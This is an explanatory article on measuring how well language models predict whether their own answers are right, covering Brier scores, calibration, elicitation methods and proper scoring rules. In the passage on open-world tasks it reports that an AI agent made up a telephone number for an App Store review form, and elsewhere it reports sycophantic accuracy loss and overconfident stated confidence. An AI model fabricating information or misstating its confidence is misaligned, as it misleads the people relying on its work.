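# Scoring a language model's confidence in its own answers with squared error

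## What it means for a model to predict whether it is right

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to write replies to users. A user can ask it a question and also ask how likely its answer is to be right. Researchers often score that probability with squared error, the square of the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Glenn Brier proposed this score for weather forecasts in 1950.

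Suppose a user asks in which year Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas. The model answers 1492 and adds that it is 80% sure. The treaty dates from 1494, so a grader marks the answer wrong. This reveals very little about the 80%. If four in five of the answers to which the model attaches that figure are right, one in five is wrong, and this may be such a case. If only three in five are right, a miss turns up two times in five. So the miss is twice as likely from an overconfident model as from a sound one, which is weak evidence. (Had the model claimed 100%, one miss would have refuted it.)

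A thousand answers given at 80% confidence are enough to test that figure. If it is right and the questions don't all depend on the same few facts, the number of correct answers will nearly always fall between about 775 and 825, so a count of 600 would be strong evidence against it. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) discusses a card game that a player should win 75% of the time. The success rate will usually fall between 74% and 76% over 10,000 deals, and between 66% and 82% over 100. Other writers had calculated a range of 12% to 99% for a single deal. Dawid rejects that range because the success rate on one deal is either 0 or 100%, which no interval usefully describes.

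The *correctness label*, *a*, is 1 if a grader judged the answer right and 0 if the grader judged it wrong. The *confidence*, *q*, is the probability the model assigns to its answer being right. In the example, *q* = 0.8 and *a* = 0. The *success probability*, *p*, is the true chance that the answer is right, given the information the predictor has. Nobody observes *p*, so an evaluator has only pairs of *q* and *a*. These pairs are enough to compute all the usual measures, and most existing test sets already supply them, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

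People want the number because it helps a person or program decide what to do with the answer. A system with a usable *q* can decline to answer, or pass the question to a person or to a stronger and more expensive model. Before a longer job, the number can help decide whether to delegate the job at all. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, answering is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds 0.9, and a system that has only *q* needs *q* to be close to *p*.

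### Calibration and discrimination

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. In symbols, Pr(*a* = 1 | *q* = *c*) = *c* for every confidence value *c* that the model uses. Calibration is usually measured with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

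*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the exact confidence values. It is usually measured by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Psychologists also distinguish calibration from discrimination when they study *metacognition*, a person's monitoring of their own knowledge. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) call these metacognitive calibration and metacognitive sensitivity.

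Two invented models show that a model can do well on one of ECE and AUROC and badly on the other. Each answers 1,000 questions and gets 500 right. The flat model gives every answer 50% confidence. Half its answers are right, so its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same confidence. The inflated model starts with 70% for each right answer and 30% for each wrong one, then adds 30 points to every score, so it reports 100% and 60%. Every right answer still ranks above every wrong one, so its AUROC is a perfect 1. But its average confidence is 80% while its accuracy is 50%, and its ECE is 0.30.

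Taking the 30 points off again would not calibrate the inflated model. Because all its right answers outrank all its wrong ones, each level of confidence holds only right answers or only wrong ones, so the only calibrated numbers are 100% and 0%. Anyone with a batch of graded answers can correct the model by reading 60% as 0%. Relabelling cannot make the flat model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones, because it gives every answer the same number. For a user without graded answers, the inflated model's 60% is badly misleading, while the flat model's 50% correctly gives the share of its answers that are right. The Brier score, which is the average of (*q* − *a*)² over a set of answers, penalizes both faults. It is 0.25 for the flat model and 0.18 for the inflated one.

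Calibration also depends on which questions are used to check it. Dawid imagines a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every evening is calibrated over the year, and so is one who always announces 0% or 100% and is always right. Dawid's remedy is to repeat the check on subsets chosen without regard to the outcomes. On odd-numbered days alone, the first forecaster fails while the second still passes. Similarly, a model that always reports 50% confidence, but gets 80% of history questions and 20% of chemistry questions right, passes on an exam with equal numbers of each even though its confidence is off by 30 points in both subjects.

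A system that abstains tends to be limited by poor discrimination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes knowing the average error rate from knowing which answers are wrong. It gives an example in which confidence is well calibrated, but cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% requires discarding more than half of the valid answers.

A predictor can score well on both calibration and discrimination even if its confidence doesn't depend on the model's answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates a predictor that has access to each question's difficulty but ignores what the model answered. It can score well on both measures because it gives high confidence on easy questions, which the model mostly answers correctly. But it would give the same confidence to a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Whether that is a defect depends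 on when one asks for the confidence.

### Before and after the answer

*Prospective* confidence is confidence given before the model answers, and *retrospective* confidence is confidence given afterward. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training models to give both. It defines the two targets as P(*a* = 1 | *x*) and P(*a* = 1 | *x*, *z*, *ŷ*), where *a* = 1 means the answer is correct, *x* is the question, *z* is the model's written reasoning and *ŷ* is its answer. If a model would answer a certain question correctly on seven attempts out of ten, its prospective confidence should be 70%. Its retrospective confidence should be higher if the reasoning holds together and lower if a step looks doubtful. A predictor that uses only the question uses all the evidence available prospectively, but retrospectively it ignores the reasoning and the answer.

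Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, distinguish P(True) from P(IK), short for "I know". P(True) is the probability that a particular answer is correct, which they describe as a question about the world. P(IK) is meant to be about the model, and is the probability that this particular model can answer the question. They acknowledge in a footnote that a predictor trained for P(IK) might instead be learning how hard a question is in general. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) deliberately ask for the model's confidence before it answers, because confidence given afterwards also reflects how well the model can check an existing answer.

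Prospective confidence takes little compute because the model can estimate it without producing an answer. It is useful for deciding whether to delegate a task and which model to use. If an answer already exists and the decision is whether to show it to a user, there is no reason to estimate confidence without looking at the answer.

### How an answer already given can have a probability

A language model normally picks each word by a random draw, so chance affects whether its answer will be right. Once the model has answered, whether it is right is no longer random. If the answer "1492" is wrong, it was wrong before the grader looked at it, so it is fair to ask what an 80% chance of its being right could mean.

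The puzzle is clearest in mathematics. *Probability interpretations*, a page on the reference site Arbital, asks for the probability that the 98,765th decimal digit of π is 0. It notes that the question is meaningless on some accounts of probability, because the digit has no tendency to come out one way or another and there are no repeated trials. Ordinary probability theory does not help either, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) observe in *Logical Induction* that a true claim about a digit of π follows from arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of it as that 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner that has not had time to compute the digit cannot be that sure. They argue that a good reasoner with no efficient way to compute a late digit should assign a probability of about 10% to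 its being a 7, and that this probability should change as the reasoner thinks longer, even without new observations of the world.

So the uncertainty comes from the predictor's limited information and computation. The date 1494 may well have appeared many times in the model's training text, but the computation that produced this answer did not retrieve it. Dawid similarly argues, from statistics, that a probability is relative to an information base, and that non-extreme probabilities make sense even for events that fuller information would settle. Someone who has only the model's record on treaty dates might put the chance that "1492" is right at 60%. Someone who also sees that the model gave the same year in nine tries out of ten might say 75%, and a reader with an encyclopedia says 0. All three can be calibrated over many questions, and if they are, the better-informed forecasts must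 average out to the less-informed ones. For example, across the cases where the first person says 60%, the second person's forecasts vary but have a mean of 60%.

This is why *p* is defined "given the information the predictor has". It is also why an evaluator shouldn't be expected to check *q* against a true probability for each answer. Dawid holds that single cases have no such objective probabilities. Evaluators judge forecasts by comparing many of them with outcomes.

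### Two uses of squared error

Using squared error to test whether a model can predict its own correctness can mean two quite different things.

One use of squared error is grading, which leaves the model unchanged and needs no access to its internals. The model writes a confidence *q*, the grader supplies the label *a*, and the evaluator averages (*q* − *a*)². *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) uses this method to test 15 leading models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. It asks each model in the prompt for a confidence and computes the Brier score from the responses.

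Squared error can also be used to fit a predictor of whether the model is right, in which case the model need not state a confidence. A researcher gathers many questions on which the model has already been scored and takes some measurements *x* for each, usually the model's internal activations. The researcher then looks for a function *f* that minimizes the average of (*f*(*x*) − *a*)², where *a* is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't. The output of this regression on a new question is the confidence. Yax and colleagues fit a *probe*, a small linear regression on the activations, and adjust the network beneath it at the same time. Instead of the 0-or-1 label, they use the probability that the original model puts on the correct option. The predictor in their experiment is a modified copy of the model with the probe attached, and this copy can no longer answer questions.

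The formula is nearly the same for a model's stated confidence and for a probe's prediction, so conclusions about one are easily misapplied to the other. A poor Brier score for stated confidence shows that the number the model writes is poor, but a probe might still find better information inside the model. A successful probe is no reason to trust the percentage the same model gives when a user asks. A hybrid approach uses the squared error of the stated number as a reward in training, which changes the numbers the model states.

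### What "open-world" adds

Multiple-choice exams are an easy setting for a model to predict whether it is right, because the questions resemble one another, the possible answers are listed, and the correct answers are not in dispute. Researchers use the phrase *open world* in more than one way for settings that lack these features. The introduction *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts it with the closed-set assumption, under which a program trained on pictures of cats and dogs treats the world as containing nothing else. An open-world system must also notice when it meets something of an unknown kind. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) use the phrase for a small number of long, messy real tasks, which people assess by reading through what the system did. The sense that matters for confidence overlaps with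 both and covers tasks from outside the distribution that supplied the training or tuning data, often with no fixed list of possible answers.

A model's track record is a weaker guide when the kind of question changes. If a user has graded a thousand of the model's answers to history questions, the fraction that were correct is a reasonable estimate of the chance that it will answer the next one correctly, because nothing sets that question apart from the rest. A question about protein folding is visibly different, so that fraction may not apply to it.

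Confidence is also harder to define for open-ended answers than for multiple choice. With four lettered options, an evaluator can read off the probability the model gives each one. An open-ended answer has no such list, and Kadavath and colleagues point out that correct paraphrases, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", split the probability between them. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) develops one way around this, which is to sample many answers, group them by meaning and use each group's share of the samples as its confidence.

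Whether the label *a* is 1 or 0 depends on what the grader decides to count as right, since an answer such as a summary can be partly right. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a study of 100 research problems in geometry, some of the model's answers were correct for the questions as written but did not solve the intended problems. Kapoor and colleagues had an AI agent build a simple phone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The app went live, but the agent lost track of some credentials, so a person had to step in, and it made up a telephone number for the review form. A confidence given before such a task is as much about the grader's decision as about the app.

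Such tasks are also expensive. The app cost about $1,000, and another experiment that Kapoor and colleagues describe, in which agents wrote a compiler, cost about $20,000. Nobody will collect a thousand labels at those prices, and ten labels are weak evidence of whether a model's confidence is accurate. Even if a model's true chance of success on each task is the 80% it states, it will succeed on six or fewer tasks in about one in eight sets of ten.

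## Getting a probability out of the model

To compute (*q* − *a*)², an evaluator first needs a probability *q* from the model. Researchers obtain it in five main ways, which differ in the access to the model they require and the computation they add.

| Method | Where the number comes from | Access needed | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | The probability the model gave to the words of its answer | Token probabilities | Almost none |
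| P(True) | The probability of "True" when a prompt asks whether the answer is true | Token probabilities | One short query |
| Stated confidence | A number in the model's reply | Text only | A few words, or one short query |
| Output consistency | The share of repeated answers that agree | Text only | One full answer per repeat |
| Probe | A regression on the model's internal activations | The model's internals and a set of graded answers | Almost none once fitted |

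A probe takes the most preparation and needs the *activations*, the numbers the network computes while producing each word. Companies that sell access to their models rarely expose these. Many do not expose token probabilities either, which is one reason text-only methods are common.

### The probability of the answer's own words

A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. On a multiple-choice exam, *q* can be the probability of the chosen letter. Kadavath and colleagues found that the letter probabilities of their largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of exams, as long as the prompt listed the options. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely.

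Multiplying the token probabilities of a longer answer gives the probability of that exact wording, which is only one of many ways to say the same thing. A false statement can also be made up of words that are each quite likely. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows".

Kadavath and colleagues worked mostly with *base* models, which have only learned to predict text. Companies turn a base model into a chatbot through *post-training*, in which they train it on example conversations and then, usually, reward it for replies that people prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that post-training harmed the calibration of GPT-4's token probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found the same effect in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) when they compared the base and chat versions of Llama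 2 70B, an open model from Meta.

Some of the damage to calibration is easy to undo. Kadavath and colleagues took a model trained on human preferences and raised its *temperature* to 2.5, which means dividing the logarithms of the probabilities by 2.5, converting them back, and rescaling so they add up to 1. This turns a 95–5 split between two options into roughly 76–24. The same temperature largely fixed calibration on three different tests, but the researchers warned that heavier training might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can repair.

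*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why base models are calibrated. Suppose a base model puts 70% on its preferred answer to each of many questions, and only 60% of these answers are right. The model would predict its training text better if it lowered that probability whenever it was 70%. Training that minimizes prediction error tends to find such easy improvements. Training on preferences doesn't push the model toward calibration, because the reward is highest when the model always gives the best-liked answer. The paper compares three versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. The version that had only been trained to imitate example replies stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version trained further on preferences did not.

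Post-training also introduces the chat format, with its markers for whose turn it is, and that format might have been the real culprit. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this on six open models and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Average ECE was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the post-trained models without the chat format, and 0.22 with it. So the training does most of the harm. The Brier score rose from 0.15 to 0.23 over the same steps, although accuracy improved by about five points. (These scores cover the model's confidence in all four options, not just in the one it chose.)

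A small base model can also help correct the confidence of a larger, post-trained chat model, without any graded answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used this method to cut GPT-4o's ECE from 21% to 7%.

### Asking whether the answer is true

P(True) avoids the problem of paraphrase by turning any answer into a true-or-false question. The evaluator samples an answer from the model, places it under the question in a new prompt, and asks whether the proposed answer is (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model assigns to "(A)" is its confidence in the answer. Kadavath and colleagues tested this method in 2022 on models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, using trivia, arithmetic, guessing the last word of a passage, school mathematics problems and short computer programs.

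Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and sat near 50% for typical answers. Adding twenty worked examples made it reasonably calibrated, mainly by moving the probabilities to the right level. The examples did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Larger models did better on almost every task. Keeping only the answers with P(True) above 0.5 raised accuracy, and raised it more for larger models. The Brier score is a poor guide to the effect of model size on the programming tasks, because the smallest models' programs nearly always failed, so a model could score well by always giving low confidence.

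Models were worse at judging their own answers than options written by people. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's mistakes resemble answers it would accept as right. Consistent with this, models of every size found it easier to tell correct answers from incorrect ones when smaller models had written them.

The most useful addition was to show the model several of its own answers first. In the paper's example, the question is who the third US president was. The prompt lists five sampled answers, including James Monroe once and Thomas Jefferson twice, followed by the question of whether "James Monroe" is true. This improved P(True) considerably on the short-answer tasks, but less on programs and worked mathematics. The list gives the model some indication of how often it produces each answer, but requires sampling four more answers per question.

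Kadavath and colleagues noted that their models had no explicit way to tell their own text from anyone else's, but the chat format provides one. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's turn, and P(True) was on average 16 points higher in the model's turn. When the models chose from a list of phrases running from "very low" to "very high", the gap was 27 points. Presenting the model's answer as if the user had proposed it therefore reduces overconfidence without extra computation. The researchers showed the models all four options in turn, so most of the answers presented as the models' own were ones they would not have given.

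A model can also judge another model's answers. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, to judge each other's MMLU answers as well as their own. Qwen predicted the correctness of Llama's answers better than Llama did, probably because Qwen is stronger on MMLU. This suggests that P(True) depends more on skill at checking answers than on any special knowledge a model has about itself.

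### Asking for a number

Stated confidence needs only a prompt such as this one:

> Question: In which year did Spain and Portugal sign the Treaty of Tordesillas?
>
> Give a short answer, and then the chance that it is right, as a whole number from 0 (surely wrong) to 100 (surely right). Use exactly this layout and add nothing else.
>
> Answer: …
> Chance: …

A program then reads the second line and divides by 100.

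Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, were the first to get calibrated numbers of this kind. They trained GPT-3 further on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions. The target for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, so an easy question of a hard type got too low a target. They measured the squared error of the stated numbers on other types of question. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the error was 0.22, against 0.37 for answer-token probability and 0.34 for a fixed guess. On multiplication and division, the error was 0.155, no better than the fixed guess and worse than the token probability's 0.104.

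Tian and colleagues asked five chat models to state their probabilities, without the extra training. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.02, compared with 0.08 for probabilities estimated from ten sampled answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, the ECE was 0.35 for stated probabilities and 0.45 for sampling. Asking GPT-4 for four guesses, each with its own probability, lowered the 0.35 to 0.20. People also become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives.

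Xiong and colleagues used a wider range of tasks, including arithmetic, law and business ethics, and their results were worse. Most of the stated numbers were multiples of 5 between 80 and 100. GPT-4's average AUROC was 0.63, and GPT-3's was 0.51, about the same as guessing.

Newer models still favor a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100, and each model's three favorite values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. But AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.88. The tests differ from those of 2023, so the comparison is loose, but a few round numbers now seem to rank answers fairly well. Small models do worse, and according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence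 more than 90% of the time. For these models, how evenly the token probabilities are spread predicts correctness better than the stated confidence does.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence about where the stated number comes from. By altering activations directly, researchers found that the number reflects richer information than the token probabilities, and that the model stores it close to the answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a less encouraging result by Miao and Ungar, who found that linear probes can read both calibration and stated confidence off the activations, but that the two lie in unrelated directions.

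### Agreement among repeated answers

To measure *output consistency*, an evaluator asks the model the same question several times and takes the share of replies that match the answer under test. Eight matches in ten give a confidence of 0.8. This estimate is rough. If the model would give that answer 80% of the time, the share has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points with ten samples and 6 with fifty. For open-ended questions, researchers usually have another model group the replies by meaning.

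Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated by this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small ones were about as well calibrated as large ones. The post-trained models were typically overconfident.

Xiong and colleagues compared two measures of confidence, a single stated number and the agreement among five samples, using GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning. On school mathematics problems, AUROC rose from 0.55 with the stated number to 0.93 with agreement. On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, it rose from 0.60 to 0.61. More samples helped further, but with diminishing returns, while the computation required grew in proportion to the number of samples.

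Agreement between sampled answers can reveal only mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. Arithmetic slips often lead to different wrong numbers, but a model that has learned a misconception will repeat it every time. This is probably why sampled probabilities did so badly on TruthfulQA in the tests by Tian and colleagues. It also means that their preference for stated numbers is compatible with Xiong and colleagues' preference for sampling, since Tian's group tested recall of facts and Xiong's group saw the largest gain in arithmetic.

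### Why token probabilities mislead after reasoning

Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. By the time such a model writes its answer, the reasoning has usually settled what the answer will be, and the probability of the answer's tokens is close to 1 whether or not it is right. With *x* for the question, *z* for the reasoning and *ŷ* for the answer, the probability that the model gives this answer to this question is

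P(*ŷ* | *x*) = Σ P(*z* | *x*) · P(*ŷ* | *x*, *z*),

where the sum runs over all the reasoning the model might have written. The token probability is only the last factor, for the one *z* that it did write. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts at a problem reason their way to 42 and 40% to 48, and the model then copies out its result with 99% probability. The token probability is 0.99 for whichever number comes up, though the model would give 42 only about 60% of the time.

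In experiments, models often settle on an answer well before they finish reasoning. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) elicits a trial answer at each step of the reasoning. In five models, 41% to 52% of the reasoning came after the trial answer first matched the final one. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) finds that a model's confidence in its eventual answer is mostly near 0 or near 1, and that a single sentence usually moves it from low to high. In one of Google's Gemma 4 models that sentence often came after only 13% to 23% of the reasoning, and in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

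Reasoning can make a model more certain without making it more accurate. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about images. The model reasoned and answered, then did so again with its earlier text still in its context. After one round, the probability of the answer rose almost to 1, but accuracy did not improve. Even within a single round, wrong answers tended to get higher probability when the reasoning had mentioned them more often.

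An evaluator can avoid this by repeating the whole process, including the reasoning, and measuring how often the answers agree, which estimates the left side of the equation. This estimate may still be miscalibrated. When the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested reasoned about school mathematics, their most common answer was nearly always right but made up much less than all of the sample, so they were underconfident. The explanation for calibration in base models fails here because it requires the model to predict, before it starts to write, how likely it is to reach each answer, which it usually can't do on a problem that needs reasoning.

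### Choices in the prompt

A model writes from left to right, so if the prompt asks for the probability before the answer, the confidence is prospective even though both arrive in the same reply. Asking for the probability in a second message gives retrospective confidence, but this did not help GPT-3.5. On science questions, Tian and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.23 when it gave the answer and probability together and 0.34 when the probability came in a second message. Xiong and colleagues instead showed the model its answer in a new conversation, and of the prompts they tried, this one improved GPT-4 most consistently. The ownership effect may again explain the difference, since nothing in a new conversation marks the answer as the model's own.

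The scale also matters. Dai and Wang tried five scales, from 0–5 up to 0–100, and 0–20 worked best for every model. The gains were modest. They measured how fully confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with 1 as the ideal, and GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. That measure splits the replies at 90% or 95% confidence, where the most common replies lie, so small shifts in stated confidence can affect it. On a scale from 60 to 100, the replies still clustered near the top. *Calibration Is Not Enough* varied both the scale and the key word ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence"), and found that these changes moved stated confidence more than rewording the question did. Brier scores from studies with different prompts are therefore not strictly comparable.

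Letting the model reason before it states its confidence usually improves its answers, which can make its confidence seem more informative than it is. In one test by Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4 with reasoning got 93.6% of school mathematics questions right and gave 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was a low 0.064, but its confidence couldn't help identify the mistakes because it was the same for every answer. Tian and colleagues found that reasoning did not noticeably improve calibration on factual questions.

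A user's guess in the prompt also affects the model's answer. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) had models forecast how conversations would end. When the user always suggested a wrong outcome, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell by 45 points. The confidence estimates, refitted to the new conditions, nevertheless had better Brier scores on average across the models.

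### Asking about effort and ability instead

There may be better questions to ask a model than "how confident are you?" In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 38 tasks in eight fields, from coding and mathematics to understanding people. After each answer, the model gave seven ratings from 1 to 10. Three concerned competence (the effort the task took, its understanding of the task, and its ability), three were closer to feelings (pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to its goals), and the last was confidence. The researchers use the ratings only as predictors and take no position on whether they reflect real self-monitoring.

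For most models, ratings of effort or ability predicted success better than confidence did, with lower effort predicting success. On the harder tasks, the best rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 7 points of AUROC in the commercial models and 9 points in the open ones. These averages are somewhat inflated because the best of several ratings was chosen after the fact. But the best rating was nearly always effort or ability, which chance would not produce. The feeling-like ratings added little. Effort did best on tasks that need reasoning, while ability and confidence did best on recall of facts, where a wrong answer may take no more work than a right one.

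A plain rating of effort or ability also did about as well as confidence from more elaborate prompts, such as a request for four guesses. Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, so the rating depends on the model as well as the task. Effort ratings still predicted success after Bhattacharyya and colleagues controlled for the length of the question and answer, and largely still did after they controlled for an outside rating of difficulty.

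An effort rating of 3 out of 10 is not a probability. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that effort had the lowest calibration error of the three main ratings, but to calculate this they had to rescale the ratings into stand-ins for probabilities. Scoring effort by squared error first requires graded answers, which are used to estimate, for each rating, how often answers with that rating are correct.

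### Refusals and unreadable replies

A model sometimes fails to give a usable answer and confidence, and how the evaluator handles these cases can change the score a great deal. For example, a model might answer 50 easy questions with 90% confidence and get 90% right, then answer 50 hard ones with 70% confidence and get 20% right. Its Brier score is 0.09 on the easy half, 0.41 on the hard half and 0.25 overall. If it refuses every hard question and the evaluator drops the refusals, its score improves to 0.09, though it is no better at judging its answers. Counting each refusal as a wrong answer at 0% confidence improves the score further, to 0.045, because each refusal then has a squared error of 0.

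*Beyond Confidence* reports how accuracy changes when a model can decline to answer. DeepSeek V3.2 got 38% of the harder questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline, after considering its confidence, effort and ability, it got 53% of the questions it answered right. Claude 4.5 Sonnet went from 28% to 42%. Some of the gain may come from the prompt to reflect. Gemini 3.0 Flash went only from 52% to 53%, and its decisions to decline matched its likely failures poorly, even though its ratings before answering did carry information about success.

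The most informative design is to require an answer and a confidence for every question, and to study refusals separately. If refusals are allowed, the Brier score should come with the share of questions answered. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks encourage guessing, because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

Unreadable replies raise the same problem, since a model is unlikely to break the required format at random. Dai and Wang report the rate of replies that fall clearly outside the scale they asked for. *Beyond Confidence* excludes a case in which a model with 3 billion parameters produced fewer than 25 valid replies on one group of tasks. An average over the remaining cases therefore leaves out tasks on which the model did too badly for anyone to measure its confidence.

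## Scoring the stated probability with squared error

The squared-error penalty is (*q* − *a*)², where *q* is the model's stated confidence and *a* is the grader's label, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence gets a penalty of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Neither result shows whether 90% was a good confidence to state, so the argument for squared error depends on the average penalty that each possible confidence would receive.

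### Why the honest number scores best

Suppose the answer has success probability *p*. The label is 1 with probability *p* and 0 with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected squared error is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *q*² − 2*pq* + *p* = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The term *p*(1 − *p*) stays the same whatever number the model states, while (*q* − *p*)² is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the honest number has the lowest expected squared error. If *p* is 0.7, that error is 0.21. Stating 0.9 raises it to 0.25, and stating 1 raises it to 0.30. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that a misstatement of size ε adds ε² to the expected squared error, in either direction and for any *p*. Small misstatements therefore add little, and being ten percentage points off adds only 0.01.

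A score is *proper* if no report has a better expected value than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. Squared error is strictly proper. Absolute error, |*q* − *a*|, looks just as natural but is not even proper. Its expected value is

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*),

which is a straight line in *q*. When *p* is above one half the line slopes down, so the best report is 1. When *p* is below one half the best report is 0. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the honest number costs 0.42 on average and a claim of certainty costs 0.30. A model that minimized absolute error would round every probability to 0 or 1, and a user could no longer tell a 55% answer from a 99% one.

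Brier designed the squared score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) to remove this kind of temptation. He complained that weather forecasters often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to analyze the weather. His version adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, such as "rain" and "no rain", so for a yes-or-no event it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the score used here.

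Statisticians later worked out what all proper scores have in common. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with describing them in general terms in 1956, and Leonard Savage with making them a foundation for the theory of subjective probability in 1971. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gave the theory its general form and became a standard journal reference in 2007.

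If a yes-or-no event has probability *p*, a model that states *p* has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*). Plotted against *p*, this is an arch that rises from 0 to a peak of 0.25 at *p* = 0.5, then returns to 0. The expected squared error of a model that always states 0.9 is a straight line. It touches the arch at *p* = 0.9 and lies above it everywhere else by (*q* − *p*)², where *q* is the stated probability, here 0.9. The tangents of any other curve that bends downward throughout also give a strictly proper score.

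Nobody observes *p*, so nobody can compute (*q* − *p*)² for a single answer. An evaluator can still compare two predictors on the same answers, because the term *p*(1 − *p*) is common to both and cancels when the evaluator subtracts one average score from the other. Here *p* is the chance of success given everything that either predictor knows. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use this to show how data can refute probabilities that no one can measure. True probabilities would have the lowest expected squared error, so a predictor that reliably scores worse than another cannot be stating them. If both predictors score equally well but disagree widely, their average forecasts differ on some large group of the cases where they disagree, and the results for that group will count against at least one of them.

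### One hundred graded answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 28 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.81 = 10.0 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 20 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36 = 10.4 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 2 × 0.64 + 18 × 0.04 = 2.0 |

The errors add up to 22.4, so the Brier score is 0.224. On its own this number is hard to interpret, because it combines the model's calibration, its discrimination and the difficulty of the questions. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to split it into three parts. Let *n* be the number of answers in a group, *N* the total number, *f* the share of the group that is right, and *r* the share of all answers that are right. Then

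Brier score = Σ (*n*/*N*)(*q* − *f*)² − Σ (*n*/*N*)(*f* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*),

where each sum runs over the groups. The parts are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

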